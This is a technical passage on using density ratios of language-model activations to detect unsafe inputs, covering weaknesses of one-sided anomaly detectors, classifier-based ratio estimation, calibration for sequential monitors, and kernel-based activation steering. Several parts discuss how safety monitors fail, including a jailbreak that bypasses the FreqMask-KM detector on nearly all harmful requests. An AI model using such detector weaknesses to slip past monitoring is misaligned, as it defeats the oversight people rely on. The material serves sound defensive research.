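By Bayes' theorem, a low permitted density q(x) makes an input suspicious only if the restricted density p(x) is not equally low. A detector that ignores p in effect treats p as constant, so it will flag harmless inputs simply because they are new.

This happened to FreqMask-KM. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe inputs, it flagged 12% to 92%, depending on the model, of inputs from two harmless datasets not in its training data. Counting these inputs as safe reduced its AUROC to between 0.27 and 0.75, and on three of the six models it ranked inputs worse than chance.

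The paper repairs this by rescaling the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the new harmless ones. This raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model, and the detector flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless inputs. The repair works because unsafe inputs and new harmless inputs mostly fall into different clusters. But it needs roughly 3,000 unsafe examples to learn how common unsafe inputs are in each cluster relative to safe ones. This relative frequency is a coarse density ratio, so the repaired detector no longer models only permitted activations.

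Ignoring p also makes a detector worse at finding familiar kinds of risk. In the bell-curve example, sanitised activations centre on 0 and restricted ones on 2. A detector that models only the sanitised activations, with a 1% false-positive rate, flags everything beyond 2.58 in either direction and catches 28% of restricted inputs, compared with 37% for the density ratio. It catches fewer because it uses some of its allowed false positives on activations near −3, where restricted inputs almost never occur.

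The loss is much greater in high dimensions. With the 4,095 useless coordinates from the earlier example added, the true density ratio still has an AUROC of 0.92, but the AUROC of the true permitted density is only about 0.51. The permitted density's score is half the squared length of the activation plus a constant, so random variation in the useless coordinates affects it far more than the difference in the useful one. The means would have to be about 13 standard deviations apart, instead of 2, for this score to reach an AUROC of 0.9.

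This is one reason to score only a few features, as LatentBiopsy and FreqMask-KM do. Llorente-Saguer found that using more principal components lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. But the choice of features determines which risks the detector can find, and you can't tell from safe data alone which choice is right.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection. If an invertible map f turns x into y = f(x), the density becomes

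q_Y(y) = q(x) / |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of f's derivatives and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume near x. A linear map stretches volume equally everywhere, so it changes all densities by the same factor and leaves their order alone. A nonlinear map can change the order.

Suppose a detector uses only an activation's length, and the logarithm of the length has a standard normal distribution. On the logarithmic scale, the density is 0.40 at length 1 and 0.24 at length 0.37, so the shorter activation looks more anomalous. On the ordinary scale, the density is 0.40 at length 1 and 0.66 at length 0.37, so the longer one does. The ranking changes even though the inputs and their probabilities are the same. A density ratio would be the same on both scales.

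Le Lan and Dinh prove that the ranking of inputs by density can be almost arbitrary. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, they construct an invertible map that makes each point's density equal its score. In two or more dimensions, another map can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. An operator therefore can't use even a perfect density estimate to determine which inputs are anomalous without a reason to prefer certain coordinates.

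They also show that a rare group can have a high density if it is tightly packed. In their example, nearly all the pixels in an image are close to black and about one in 1,000 is white. (The paper prints this share as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.) The near-black pixels spread over 1,000 times as much colour space as the white ones, so both groups have the same density. A density threshold would flag neither group. It would flag only an even rarer dark grey that people could hardly tell from black.

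The maps in the proofs are contrived, but a language model's layers are also nonlinear maps, and nobody designed them to make density track risk. In one test on LLaMA3-8B, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.80 at layer 24 and 0.96 at layer 25. Adjacent layers probably contain much the same information, so the difference may reflect how each layer represents it, although part of it may come from training a new autoencoder for each layer.

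Some detectors use coordinates chosen to reveal particular anomalies. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) divides each coordinate of the change in activation between consecutive layers by its standard deviation on calibration data. This gives more weight to coordinates that normally vary little, where the paper finds the clearest signs of misbehaviour. The choice is sensible, but it relies on knowledge about misbehaviour that permitted data don't contain.

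### The densest point can be the least typical

High density doesn't guarantee that an input is normal either. For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions,

ln q(x) = −(d/2) ln 2π − ‖x‖²/2

The density is highest at the origin. With d = 4,096, the squared length of a typical activation is about 4,096, so the log density at the origin is about 2,048 nats higher than at a typical point. But the region near the origin has so little volume that samples almost never fall there. Their distance from the origin is typically 64, give or take about 0.7, and the chance of one landing within 32 is below 10⁻⁵⁶⁵.

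Ganguly and colleagues measured how far 10,000 safe text embeddings, each with 1,024 coordinates, lay from their mean. The distances fell in a narrow band that closely matched the theory.

A detector that flags only low densities would treat an activation at the origin as the safest possible input. Scored activations could fall near the origin if an operator fits the density to single tokens but scores averages over tokens. The average of 100 independent activations from this distribution would lie about 6.4 from the origin, closer than any single activation would come. The fitted model would assign that average a far higher density than any normal input, whatever the text was about.

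The usual remedy is a typicality test, which flags inputs whose log density is far above or below the average on permitted data. This solves the problem at the origin, but the result still depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh point out that an invertible map can make the density the same everywhere, and then every input passes the test.

### Risks missing from the restricted sample

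Despite these problems, a one-sided score may catch kinds of risk that nobody has recorded, because it can at least show that an input is unlike permitted ones, whereas a density ratio is unreliable far from both samples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes the aim as catching anomalous behaviour the first time it arises in deployment, and fits its detectors only to activations from trusted data.

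The best evidence comes from adding one-sided scores to a detector trained on harmful examples. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined guard models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe text, with a Mahalanobis detector and a detector based on perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the text). The combination raised the average share of failures detected by 7 percentage points and improved on the guard model alone on all but one dataset. The Mahalanobis detector helped most on datasets whose activations lay furthest from the line between the safe and unsafe training examples. Many other test sets looked much like the training data, perhaps because a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training, which a one-sided detector can't recover.

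Ganguly and colleagues report stronger results from a detector fitted to about 40,000 safe prompts. It uses text embeddings rather than activations and measures how each text relates to its nearest neighbours. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, its false-positive rate at a 95% detection rate was 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for the best existing method. The safe texts in this test came from the same instruction datasets as the training data, and none were tweets, so the detector may partly have learned to tell tweets from instructions. In that case, harmless tweets would also score high.

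New attacks don't always look unusual, either. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* tested FreqMask-KM against an attack that adjusts its prompt until the model stops refusing. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests with LLaMA3-8B and 47 of 50 with Qwen2-1.5B, and the detector flagged none of them. The attack wasn't designed to lower the anomaly score, so an attacker who knew about the detector could presumably do at least as well.

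## Estimating the ratio directly with a classifier

An operator with samples of both restricted and sanitised activations can train a classifier to tell them apart instead of estimating each density. With enough data, the classifier's output differs from the log density ratio only by a known constant. But when the two samples are far apart, a classifier can rank inputs almost perfectly and still misestimate the ratio by many orders of magnitude.

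### From class probabilities to a density ratio

Suppose the training set has n_p restricted and n_q sanitised activations. A small region of volume v around x contains on average n_p·p(x)·v restricted points and n_q·q(x)·v sanitised ones. The log odds that a training point at x is restricted are therefore

ln [n_p·p(x) / (n_q·q(x))] = ln [p(x) / q(x)] + ln (n_p / n_q)

Logistic regression fits a function h(x) to these log odds by minimising the logistic loss, which is the negative log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so h(x) estimates the risk score plus ln(n_p/n_q).

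With 1,000 restricted and 9,000 sanitised activations, the constant is −2.2, so the operator adds 2.2 to h(x) to get the risk score. If one deployed input in 10,000 is restricted, the operator then adds the log prior odds of −9.2 to get the log odds that an input is restricted. Leaving out the 2.2 would understate the odds by a factor of nine.

Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, build the ratio of sample sizes into the loss, so that the h that minimises it is the log density ratio. They also point out that h doesn't have to be constrained to be a difference between two normalised log densities, because the minimum has this form automatically. The result assumes unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to represent the true ratio.

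### The linear probe as a ratio estimate

Suppose both samples follow normal distributions with means μ_p and μ_q and the same covariance matrix Σ. Up to a shared constant,

ln p(x) = −½ (x − μ_p)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_p)

and ln q(x) is the same with μ_q. The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears in both and cancels in the difference, which leaves

s(x) = wᵀx + b, with w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_p − μ_q) and b = −½ wᵀ(μ_p + μ_q)

This is a linear probe with Fisher's weights. In the bell-curve example, it gives the score 2x − 2, as before.

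If the covariances differ, the squared terms no longer cancel, and the score becomes

s(x) = ½ (x − μ_q)ᵀ Σ_q⁻¹ (x − μ_q) − ½ (x − μ_p)ᵀ Σ_p⁻¹ (x − μ_p) + ½ ln (|Σ_q| / |Σ_p|)

A classifier can learn this score if it also receives the squares and pairwise products of the coordinates as inputs. In 4,096 dimensions that adds about 8.4 million weights, compared with 4,097 in total for the linear probe, so the quadratic version is practical only after projecting the activations to fewer dimensions. In 64 dimensions it adds 2,080 weights. If one sample is wider than the other in every direction, the quadratic score assigns all sufficiently remote activations to the wider sample, as happens with unequal kernel bandwidths.

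A linear probe trained with the logistic loss is thus a density-ratio estimate under a strong assumption. The assumption is slightly weaker than normality, however. The log ratio is linear whenever

p(x) = q(x) · exp(wᵀx + b)

and q can have any shape at all, which the probe never has to learn. But the assumption fails if restricted activations differ from sanitised ones in their spread or form separate clusters in several directions. In that case the probe's score is only the best linear approximation, and more data will not turn it into the true ratio.

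### What regularisation does to the scores

When there are fewer activations than dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the two samples perfectly. Whenever it can, logistic regression has no finite solution, because doubling the weights and the offset b keeps every training point on its correct side and increases the classifier's confidence, which lowers the loss. Training would keep increasing the weights, and the size of the scores would depend on when the operator stopped it.

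The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large weights to the average loss:

average logistic loss + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

With equal sample sizes, setting w and b to zero gives an average loss of ln 2 and no penalty. The best weights cannot do worse than this, so their penalty is at most ln 2, and

‖w‖ ≤ √(2 ln 2 / λ)

The scores of two activations differ by at most this number times the distance between them. The penalty therefore keeps scores finite on the activations a model produces, but the score still grows without limit along the direction w.

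The six points from the one-dimensional kernel example show how much the choice of λ matters. Any boundary between 0.5, the highest sanitised point, and 1.0, the lowest restricted one, separates the samples. Penalised logistic regression puts it at 0.75 and gives these scores:

| Penalty λ | Weight | Score at 0.9 | Score at 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.21 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.79 | 0.57 | 20 |
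| 0.001 | 8.76 | 1.3 | 46 |

All three classifiers rank every possible input in the same order, but their estimates of the strength of the evidence differ. At 6.0, the estimated likelihood ratio is about 1,800 or about 10²⁰, depending on the classifier. The penalty plays the same role here as the bandwidth in a kernel estimate.

A very strong penalty has the same effect as a very wide bandwidth. The predicted probabilities all stay close to ½, and the weights approach (μ_p − μ_q)/4λ, with the sample means in place of the true ones. The probe then ranks inputs by their projection onto the difference in means, and λ affects only the scale of the scores.

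### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this kind of failure the density-chasm problem. They found that classifiers usually estimate ratios well when the KL divergence between the two distributions is below about 20 nats, but often very badly when it is larger. The threshold is empirical, and some estimates fail below it.

Their simplest demonstration uses two normal distributions centred on zero, a narrow one with standard deviation 10⁻⁶ and a broad one with standard deviation 1. The true log ratio is

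s(x) = 13.8 − 5 × 10¹¹ · x²

Rhodes and colleagues gave the classifier the correct constant, 13.8, and left only the coefficient of x² to estimate. They searched a grid of values for the one that minimised the logistic loss, so neither a wrong model nor poor optimisation could explain an error. Even with 10,000 samples, the estimate was far from the true value. Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly. Two other common loss functions gave the same result. The KL divergence from the narrow distribution to the broad one is 13.3 nats, below the 20-nat threshold, but in the other direction it is about 5 × 10¹¹ nats.

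The cause is a gap in the data. Among 10,000 points from the broad distribution, the one nearest zero is typically about 10⁻⁴ away, or 100 standard deviations of the narrow distribution, so no point shows how quickly the ratio falls in between. A coefficient 100 times too small separates the two samples as well as the correct one, but at x = 2 × 10⁻⁵ it gives a score of about +12 when the true score is −186. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* also attributes the problem to the lack of samples in the low-density region between the distributions.

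The loss also becomes less sensitive to the distance between the distributions as they move apart. Gutmann and colleagues show that, with equal sample sizes, the lowest achievable loss (the sum of the two class averages) is 2 ln 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance that cannot exceed 2 ln 2 in their definition. Once the distributions barely overlap, this divergence is close to its maximum, so the lowest achievable loss is close to zero whether the KL divergence is 20 nats or 200. Their plots of a ten-dimensional example show the loss flattening around its minimum as the distributions move apart.

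A short calculation shows how many points an operator would need. Sanitised activations with a true ratio above k are rare, because q is at most p/k throughout that region and p integrates to at most one there:

Q(r(x) ≥ k) ≤ 1/k

Fewer than one sanitised activation in 485 million has a score of 20 nats or more. A sample of ordinary size contains none, so it gives no direct information about ratios that large.

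### The chasm in 4,096 dimensions

Very small differences can add up to a chasm when there are thousands of coordinates. Suppose that activations have 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates with standard deviation 1, and that each mean is 0.1 higher in the restricted sample. A single coordinate is nearly useless as a detector, with a KL divergence of 0.005 nats and an AUROC of 0.53. For all of them together,

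KL(p‖q) = ½ × 4,096 × 0.1² = 20.5 nats

The two means are √(4,096 × 0.1²) = 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line joining them. The true ratio has an AUROC of 0.999997, and a threshold at zero misclassifies only about seven activations in 10,000. With training samples of 10,000 activations each, a classifier with 4,097 free weights could almost certainly fit even those few by using chance patterns in other directions. The samples would then be perfectly separable, and the penalty would again determine the size of the scores, though their ranking could remain excellent.

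These results depend heavily on the independence assumption. If every pair of coordinates had a correlation of 0.1, the same shifts would give a KL divergence of only 0.05 nats and an AUROC of 0.59, because the variation shared across coordinates would hide a shift they all had in common. If the correlation were still 0.1 but half the coordinates shifted up and half down, the KL divergence would be 22.8 nats, slightly more than without correlation. An operator can therefore learn very little from the average shift per coordinate about whether there is a density chasm.

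### Telescoping: a chain of easier ratios

Rhodes and colleagues' solution is to replace one easy classification problem by several harder ones. They place intermediate distributions, called waymarks, between p = p₀ and q = p_m and use the identity

p₀(x)/p_m(x) = p₀(x)/p₁(x) × p₁(x)/p₂(x) × … × p_(m−1)(x)/p_m(x)

A separate classifier estimates each factor, and the estimated log ratios add up to the risk score. Nobody needs formulas for the intermediate distributions. To create samples from them, the method draws random pairs, x₀ from p and x_m from q, and mixes them:

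x_k = √(1 − α_k²) · x₀ + α_k · x_m

The numbers α_k rise from 0 to 1. If p and q have the same variance in each coordinate, the waymarks have that variance too, which makes neighbouring distributions harder to tell apart. In the main experiments the classifiers share most of a neural network and have separate final layers.

In the 4,096-coordinate example, three waymarks with evenly spaced means would divide the distance into four steps. The KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so each step has a divergence of 20.5/16 ≈ 1.3 nats, well within the range a classifier can estimate.

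In the one-dimensional experiment, telescoping with 100 samples gave a better estimate than a single classifier with 100,000. Rhodes and colleagues also tested it on normal distributions with up to 320 dimensions, where it accurately estimated divergences as large as 80 nats, while single classifiers became severely inaccurate above 20 nats. They chose the number and spacing of waymarks by trial and error. If a classifier's loss falls close to zero during training, that is a sign that its step is still too large. In a sensitivity test on images of handwritten digits, varying the number of waymarks from 5 to 30 made little difference.

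Rhodes and colleagues noticed a weakness in this method but did not find it harmful in their tests. Each classifier is trained on samples from two neighbouring waymarks, but the product combines the ratios from all the classifiers for the same new activation. In the example, the classifier nearest the sanitised end has an average log ratio of 1.3 nats on samples from its own numerator distribution. On restricted activations, which were not in its training data, the correct average is 9.0 nats. The classifier must extrapolate to reach this value, and any error it makes is added directly to the total log ratio.

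### Adding classes instead of a chain

Srivastava and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the telescoping paper, later found that this extrapolation can cause large errors. In a one-dimensional test, each classifier in the chain was accurate on its own training distributions but inaccurate on samples from p and q.

Their alternative trains one classifier to distinguish p, q and one or more auxiliary distributions m₁, …, m_K. The classifier has a function h_c for each class c and models the class probabilities as

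P(c | x) = π_c · exp(h_c(x)) / Σ_k π_k · exp(h_k(x))

where π_c is the share of class c in training. At the minimum of the loss, these equal the true probabilities, π_c·p_c(x) / Σ_k π_k·p_k(x). Dividing the probability for p by the one for q cancels the denominators and the class shares, so

ln [p(x)/q(x)] = h_p(x) − h_q(x)

The equation holds wherever any of the distributions has nonzero density. If the auxiliary distributions overlap both p and q, the classifier gets training data in the gap between p and q. In one dimension, a single broad, heavy-tailed distribution is enough. For high-dimensional normal data, Srivastava and colleagues mix pairs of samples, as in telescoping, and let some mixtures extend beyond p and q so that the mixtures surround both.

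The following results, in nats, show the true average log ratio and the estimates:

| Dimensions | True value | One binary classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40, equal means | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 40, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 160, equal means | 40 | 21 | 34 | 39 |
| 160, different means | 136 | 25 | 69 | 134 |
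| 320, equal means | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The binary classifier never gave an estimate above 30 nats, even when the true value was 356. When the true value was 20 nats, its estimate was off by almost half. Estimates from the method in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, which first applies an invertible network, stayed below 15 nats. Telescoping did reasonably well when only the covariances differed, but much worse when the means differed too. The second case is more likely for restricted and sanitised activations.

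The multinomial method is clearly the best of these, but the test favored it because the method used quadratic functions and the true log ratios of normal distributions are also quadratic. Srivastava and colleagues also tried heavier-tailed distributions that do not fit the quadratic form, and the estimates stayed within about 10% of the truth. But a 10% error in a log ratio of 100 nats is 10 nats, which is more than the log prior odds against an input being restricted when one in 10,000 is (about 9.2 nats). They give no bound on the error and acknowledge that the choice of auxiliary distributions strongly affects the result.

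An operator could probably use ordinary traffic as an auxiliary class, alongside mixtures of the two samples. This would train the classifier on everyday inputs without adding them to the sanitised sample, so the pairing would stay intact.

### Recent methods

The newest estimators take the number of waymarks to infinity. They define a continuous path of distributions p_t, with p₀ now the sanitised density and p₁ the restricted one, and write the log ratio as

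ln [p(x)/q(x)] = ∫₀¹ ∂/∂t ln p_t(x) dt

A neural network learns the integrand, the rate at which the log density at x changes along the path. Early versions had to evaluate the network at many values of t for every new input, which would take a lot of compute in a monitor. In *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025), the network instead learns averages of this rate over intervals of t, which removes the numerical integration. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, write the integrand as a sum of fixed functions of t whose integrals they know in advance. The network supplies the coefficients, so one evaluation gives the whole log ratio.

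The one-step method was tested on normal distributions with 40 to 160 dimensions and true divergences of 10 to 40 nats. With Gaussian functions of t, the typical error was below 0.3 nats for divergences up to 30 nats and about 1.5 nats at a divergence of 40. With a less smooth family of functions, the error at 40 was about 21 nats. The operator would need held-out data to choose between the two families, and the true ratio is not known for real activations.

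The same paper shows that a poor ratio estimate can also ruin the ranking. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained estimators to compare CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a large auxiliary collection of images. They then tested whether the scores separated CIFAR-10 from four other datasets. Ordinary classifier-based estimates had AUROCs of at most 0.60, and the one-step method reached 0.89. On the harder CIFAR-100 set, its AUROC against similar images was only 0.61. The other datasets were not part of the training comparison, so this test depends on how the estimates extrapolate, and an estimate that ranks the two training distributions well may still rank other data poorly.

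These experiments used synthetic data or raw pixels. None of these papers tests its estimator on a language model's activations.

### Which uses need the value

Some uses of a risk score depend only on how it ranks inputs. If the operator sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores on held-out permitted inputs, applying any increasing transformation to the score doesn't change which inputs are flagged. The AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate don't change either. For such a detector, the density chasm may do little harm as long as new inputs resemble the training samples.

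Other uses need the value in nats:

- When the operator converts a score into a probability, an error of 5 nats changes the odds by a factor of 148.
- Combining detectors by adding their scores requires a common scale. Suppose two detectors with independent evidence should give 3 and −2, for a total of 1. If the second detector's scores are three times too large, the total becomes −3, and the verdict reverses.
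- Monitoring a conversation as it unfolds may require adding evidence until the total crosses a limit.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, trace the last use to Wald's sequential probability ratio test. For a 1% false-positive rate and a 10% miss rate, Wald's usual approximation puts the alarm threshold at ln(0.9/0.01) ≈ 4.5 nats. If the scores are twice as large as they should be, the alarm goes off at only 2.25 nats of real evidence, which is a likelihood ratio of about 9 instead of 90.

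Errors also accumulate when a monitor adds scores over tokens. Random errors partly cancel, but a consistent bias of 0.05 nats per token, which would be hard to notice, adds up to 25 nats over 500 tokens. Adding single-token scores can also count the same evidence many times, because each activation already reflects the earlier tokens. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues give the correct increment, which is the ratio for the history and the new observation together, divided by the ratio for the history alone.

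A log-ratio score can have the right sign but the wrong size, even when it comes with an uncertainty estimate. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) computed credible intervals for log ratios in 20 dimensions. Some intervals missed the true value but lay entirely on the correct side of zero, and intervals rarely lay entirely on the wrong side.

For this reason, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues accept a classifier's output as a ratio only after separate calibration checks. One check follows from the inequality above. If the scores are correct, at most a fraction e^(−t) of held-out sanitised activations can score above t. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, finding more than 5% above 3 nats would show that the scores are too high, unless sampling error explains the excess. The same limit applies to restricted activations that score below −t. Passing both checks doesn't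 prove the scores are right, because scores too close to zero pass easily.

If the scores fail, the operator can fit a new scale and offset by logistic regression on held-out data, with the old score as the only input. This corrects the overall scale, but the operator can check the correction only where both samples have points. At most one sanitised activation in 10,000 should score above 9.2 nats, so a held-out set of 1,000 would usually contain none, whether or not the scores in that range were correct.

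## COBRAS: a kernel density ratio on length-normalised activations

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) applies a kernel density ratio to a language model's activations for steering rather than detection. The method, COBRAS, records activations on examples of desired and undesired behaviour and estimates a kernel density for each set. It then pushes new activations in the direction that most quickly raises the ratio of desired to undesired density. A separate support score measures how far an input lies from the recorded examples, and COBRAS weakens or cancels the push for inputs far from them.

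The experiments test whether steering improves the model's answers, not whether the ratio separates two kinds of input, so they support the ratio as a risk detector only indirectly. In the notation used so far, undesired examples correspond to the restricted sample, with density p, and desired examples to the sanitised sample, with density q. COBRAS steers activations to lower ln p̂ − ln q̂.

### Why COBRAS drops length

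COBRAS divides each activation by its length, which places it on a sphere of radius 1, and measures the distance between two activations by the angle between them:

θ(x, y) = arccos(x·y)

COBRAS restores the original length after steering. The justification is that lengths vary little within a layer. Dalili and colleagues recorded last-token activations on 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The standard deviation of the lengths was 2.5% to 7.3% of the layer's mean in the four main models. Individual layers sometimes varied more, by up to 16.5% in the first three layers of Falcon-7B and 14.6% in a later layer of GPT-OSS-20B. They acknowledge that normalising activations to a sphere may not suit every architecture or layer.

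Length can be informative even when it varies little. If lengths had a standard deviation of 5% of the mean, and restricted activations were on average 5% longer than sanitised ones, length alone would have an AUROC of 0.76. The reported figures pool correct and incorrect answers, so they don't show whether the two differ in length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that seven language models represent concepts mainly in direction, but that length still matters for the stability and side effects of steering.

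Averaging activations over tokens shortens them. Length normalisation helps a detector by removing this effect, but it removes only one of 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in that space are 90° apart, give or take 0.9°, so distances remain almost as concentrated as before.

### From kernel sums to a steering direction

The kernel has the same form as before, with the angle in place of the straight-line distance:

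K(x, y) = exp(−θ(x, y)² / 2h²)

Averaging K(x, y) over the undesired examples gives p̂(x), and averaging it over the desired ones gives q̂(x), up to a constant that cancels if both use the same bandwidth. The gradient of the log ratio is then

h² · ∇ ln [q̂(x) / p̂(x)] = weighted average of arrows from x to desired examples − weighted average of arrows from x to undesired examples

Each arrow points along the sphere, and its length is the angle it spans. An example's weight is its kernel value divided by the sum of the kernel values in its sample, so the weights in each sample add up to one even if all of its examples are far away.

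Abdullaev and colleagues use the gradient of the difference between the two kernel averages, which lacks this normalisation and can point the opposite way to the log-ratio gradient. In the earlier example with six one-dimensional points and a bandwidth of 0.5, an activation at 2.5 sits on the highest restricted point. The log-ratio gradient pulls it down towards the sanitised points with a strength of 2.0 and pushes it up, away from the other restricted points, with a strength of only 0.13. With the difference of averages, the distant sanitised points have almost no weight, so the activation moves up, away from every sanitised point.

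COBRAS also weights the examples by solving a transport problem. It looks for the way of moving the undesired sample onto the desired one that stays closest, in KL divergence, to random diffusion on the sphere. The solution is called a Schrödinger bridge. For recorded samples, it is a table giving the share of probability that moves from undesired example j to desired example i:

P_ji = φ_j · ψ_i · exp(−θ_ji² / 2ε)

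The Sinkhorn algorithm adjusts the factors φ and ψ in turn until every row and column has the right total. A desired example then gets more weight if the transport problem links it closely to undesired examples near x.

As ε grows, the exponential approaches 1 for every pair, the transport weights become equal, and the steering direction becomes the gradient of the plain kernel log ratio. Dalili and colleagues prove that the two gradients differ by at most 2π(e^(π²/2ε) − 1). They never differ by more than 4π anyway, so the bound is informative only if ε exceeds about 4.5. In the experiments, ε is the square of the median angle between near neighbours, so that angle would have to exceed 120° for the bound to be informative. Neighbouring activations are surely much closer than that.

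The proof also assumes a fixed bandwidth shared by both samples, but the experiments choose a separate bandwidth for each sample at every step. Dalili and colleagues say their result doesn't establish that the practical steering rule is optimal. They also leave open whether the estimated gradient approaches the true one as the samples grow.

To score risk, an operator would have to compute ln p̂ − ln q̂ from the plain kernel sums. COBRAS derives its direction from a ratio of two transport-weighted kernel sums and holds the weights fixed while differentiating, although they depend on x. This ratio can't be used directly as a risk score because, in the limit of large ε, each weighted sum is a constant times p̂(x)·q̂(x), so the ratio is the same for every activation.

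### Earlier steering methods as log-ratio gradients

An appendix by Dalili and colleagues interprets five earlier steering methods as steps along the gradient of a log density ratio. They differ in what they assume about the densities and in whether they work on the sphere:

| Method | Assumption | Steering direction |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) | Both samples are normal with identity covariance | Difference in means |
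| Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) | The log ratio is linear | Weights of a logistic probe |
| SphericalSteer | Desired directions cluster around one mean direction; undesired ones are uniform | Along the sphere towards that mean direction |
| Householder pseudo-rotation | The log ratio is linear, on the sphere | Initially towards the activation's mirror image across the probe's boundary |
| ODESteer | The log ratio is linear in polynomial features | Gradient of the fitted log ratio |
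| COBRAS | Kernel estimates on the sphere, with transport weights | Towards desired examples and away from undesired ones |

The first two rows follow from the derivations of linear scores given earlier. The correspondence covers only the direction in which each method moves an activation, not the distance. A method's success also doesn't confirm the assumption in its row, because different densities can give the same direction. For example, SphericalSteer's direction would be the same if undesired activations clustered around the opposite point of the sphere instead of being spread uniformly over it.

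*ODESteer* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the density ratio directly with a classifier. It scales activations to unit length, computes 8,000 random features that approximate a quadratic polynomial, and fits a logistic regression to them. After correcting for the sample sizes, it uses the fitted log ratio as a barrier function, a tool from control theory that is positive in the desired region and negative outside it. It then follows the gradient of this function in ten small steps, recalculating the direction after each.

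Zhao and colleagues also tested a single large step and compared both versions with ITI, whose classifier is linear. On TruthfulQA, the shares of answers that were both truthful and informative were:

| Model | Linear (ITI) | ODESteer, one step | ODESteer, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 34.7% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.4% | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 54.4% | 62.1% | 63.2% |

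One step was enough for most of the gain over ITI. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the nonlinear features, but length normalisation may explain part of it. Their features approximate the kernel (0.1·x·y + 1)², which expands to 1 + 0.2·x·y + 0.01·(x·y)². Since x·y cannot exceed 1 for unit-length activations, the quadratic term is at most a twentieth the size of the linear one. A linear probe on unit-length activations would have been a useful comparison.

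### The support gate

Far from the data, a kernel log ratio mostly reflects the bandwidths, so COBRAS needs a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Its support score multiplies two kernel sums, weighted by the transport factors, and takes the negative logarithm:

u(x) = −ln [Σⱼ φⱼ·K(x, undesired example j) × Σᵢ ψᵢ·K(x, desired example i)]

A higher u means less support. COBRAS compares u at the last token of the prompt with the scores of reference prompts known to be familiar. If r is the share of reference prompts with a lower score, it multiplies the steering strength by

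g = min {1, (1 − r) / (1 − c)}

where the operator chooses the coverage c. With c = 0.7, steering keeps its full strength up to the 70th percentile, has half strength at the 85th, and stops when u exceeds every reference score. The same g applies to the whole answer.

The gate's bandwidth is only a sixteenth of the typical angle between near neighbours. At that typical angle, a kernel's height is e^(−128), so the nearest examples dominate each sum. Dalili and colleagues show that as the bandwidth shrinks, the score approaches

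u(x) ≈ (D_p² + D_q²) / 2h²

where D_p and D_q are the angles to the nearest undesired and desired examples. This is the high-dimensional kernel risk score with a sum in place of the difference. The bandwidth matters less here because the gate uses only the rank of u among the reference prompts.

The sum is a questionable rule for a risk detector. An activation very close to a restricted example but far from every sanitised one can have less support than one moderately far from both. For example, squared distances of 1 and 9 add up to 10, while 4 and 4 add up to 8. A detector that abstained on low support could therefore abstain on some of the clearest restricted inputs. The earlier rule of abstaining only if both densities are low would avoid this.

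Dalili and colleagues tested whether u separates TruthfulQA prompts from four other sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA (both general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions). With c = 0.7, the AUROCs and the average share of steering strength that the gate retained were:

| Prompts | AUROC, LLaMA3.1-8B | Strength kept | AUROC, Mistral-7B | Strength kept |
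|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.838 | 49.9% | 0.949 | 15.9% |
| TriviaQA | 0.899 | 30.5% | 0.917 | 25.1% |
| GSM8K | 0.978 | 7.3% | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 1.000 | 0.0% | 1.000 | under 0.1% |

TruthfulQA prompts kept 85.1%, the value the formula implies for the reference set. The near-perfect results on GSM8K and MMLU are partly due to format, because those prompts began with worked examples. The other two sets used the same instruction as TruthfulQA and were harder to separate from it. The TruthfulQA prompts were also used for calibration, and some of the recorded examples probably came from the same questions, so new TruthfulQA-style questions might look less familiar.

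### Steering results

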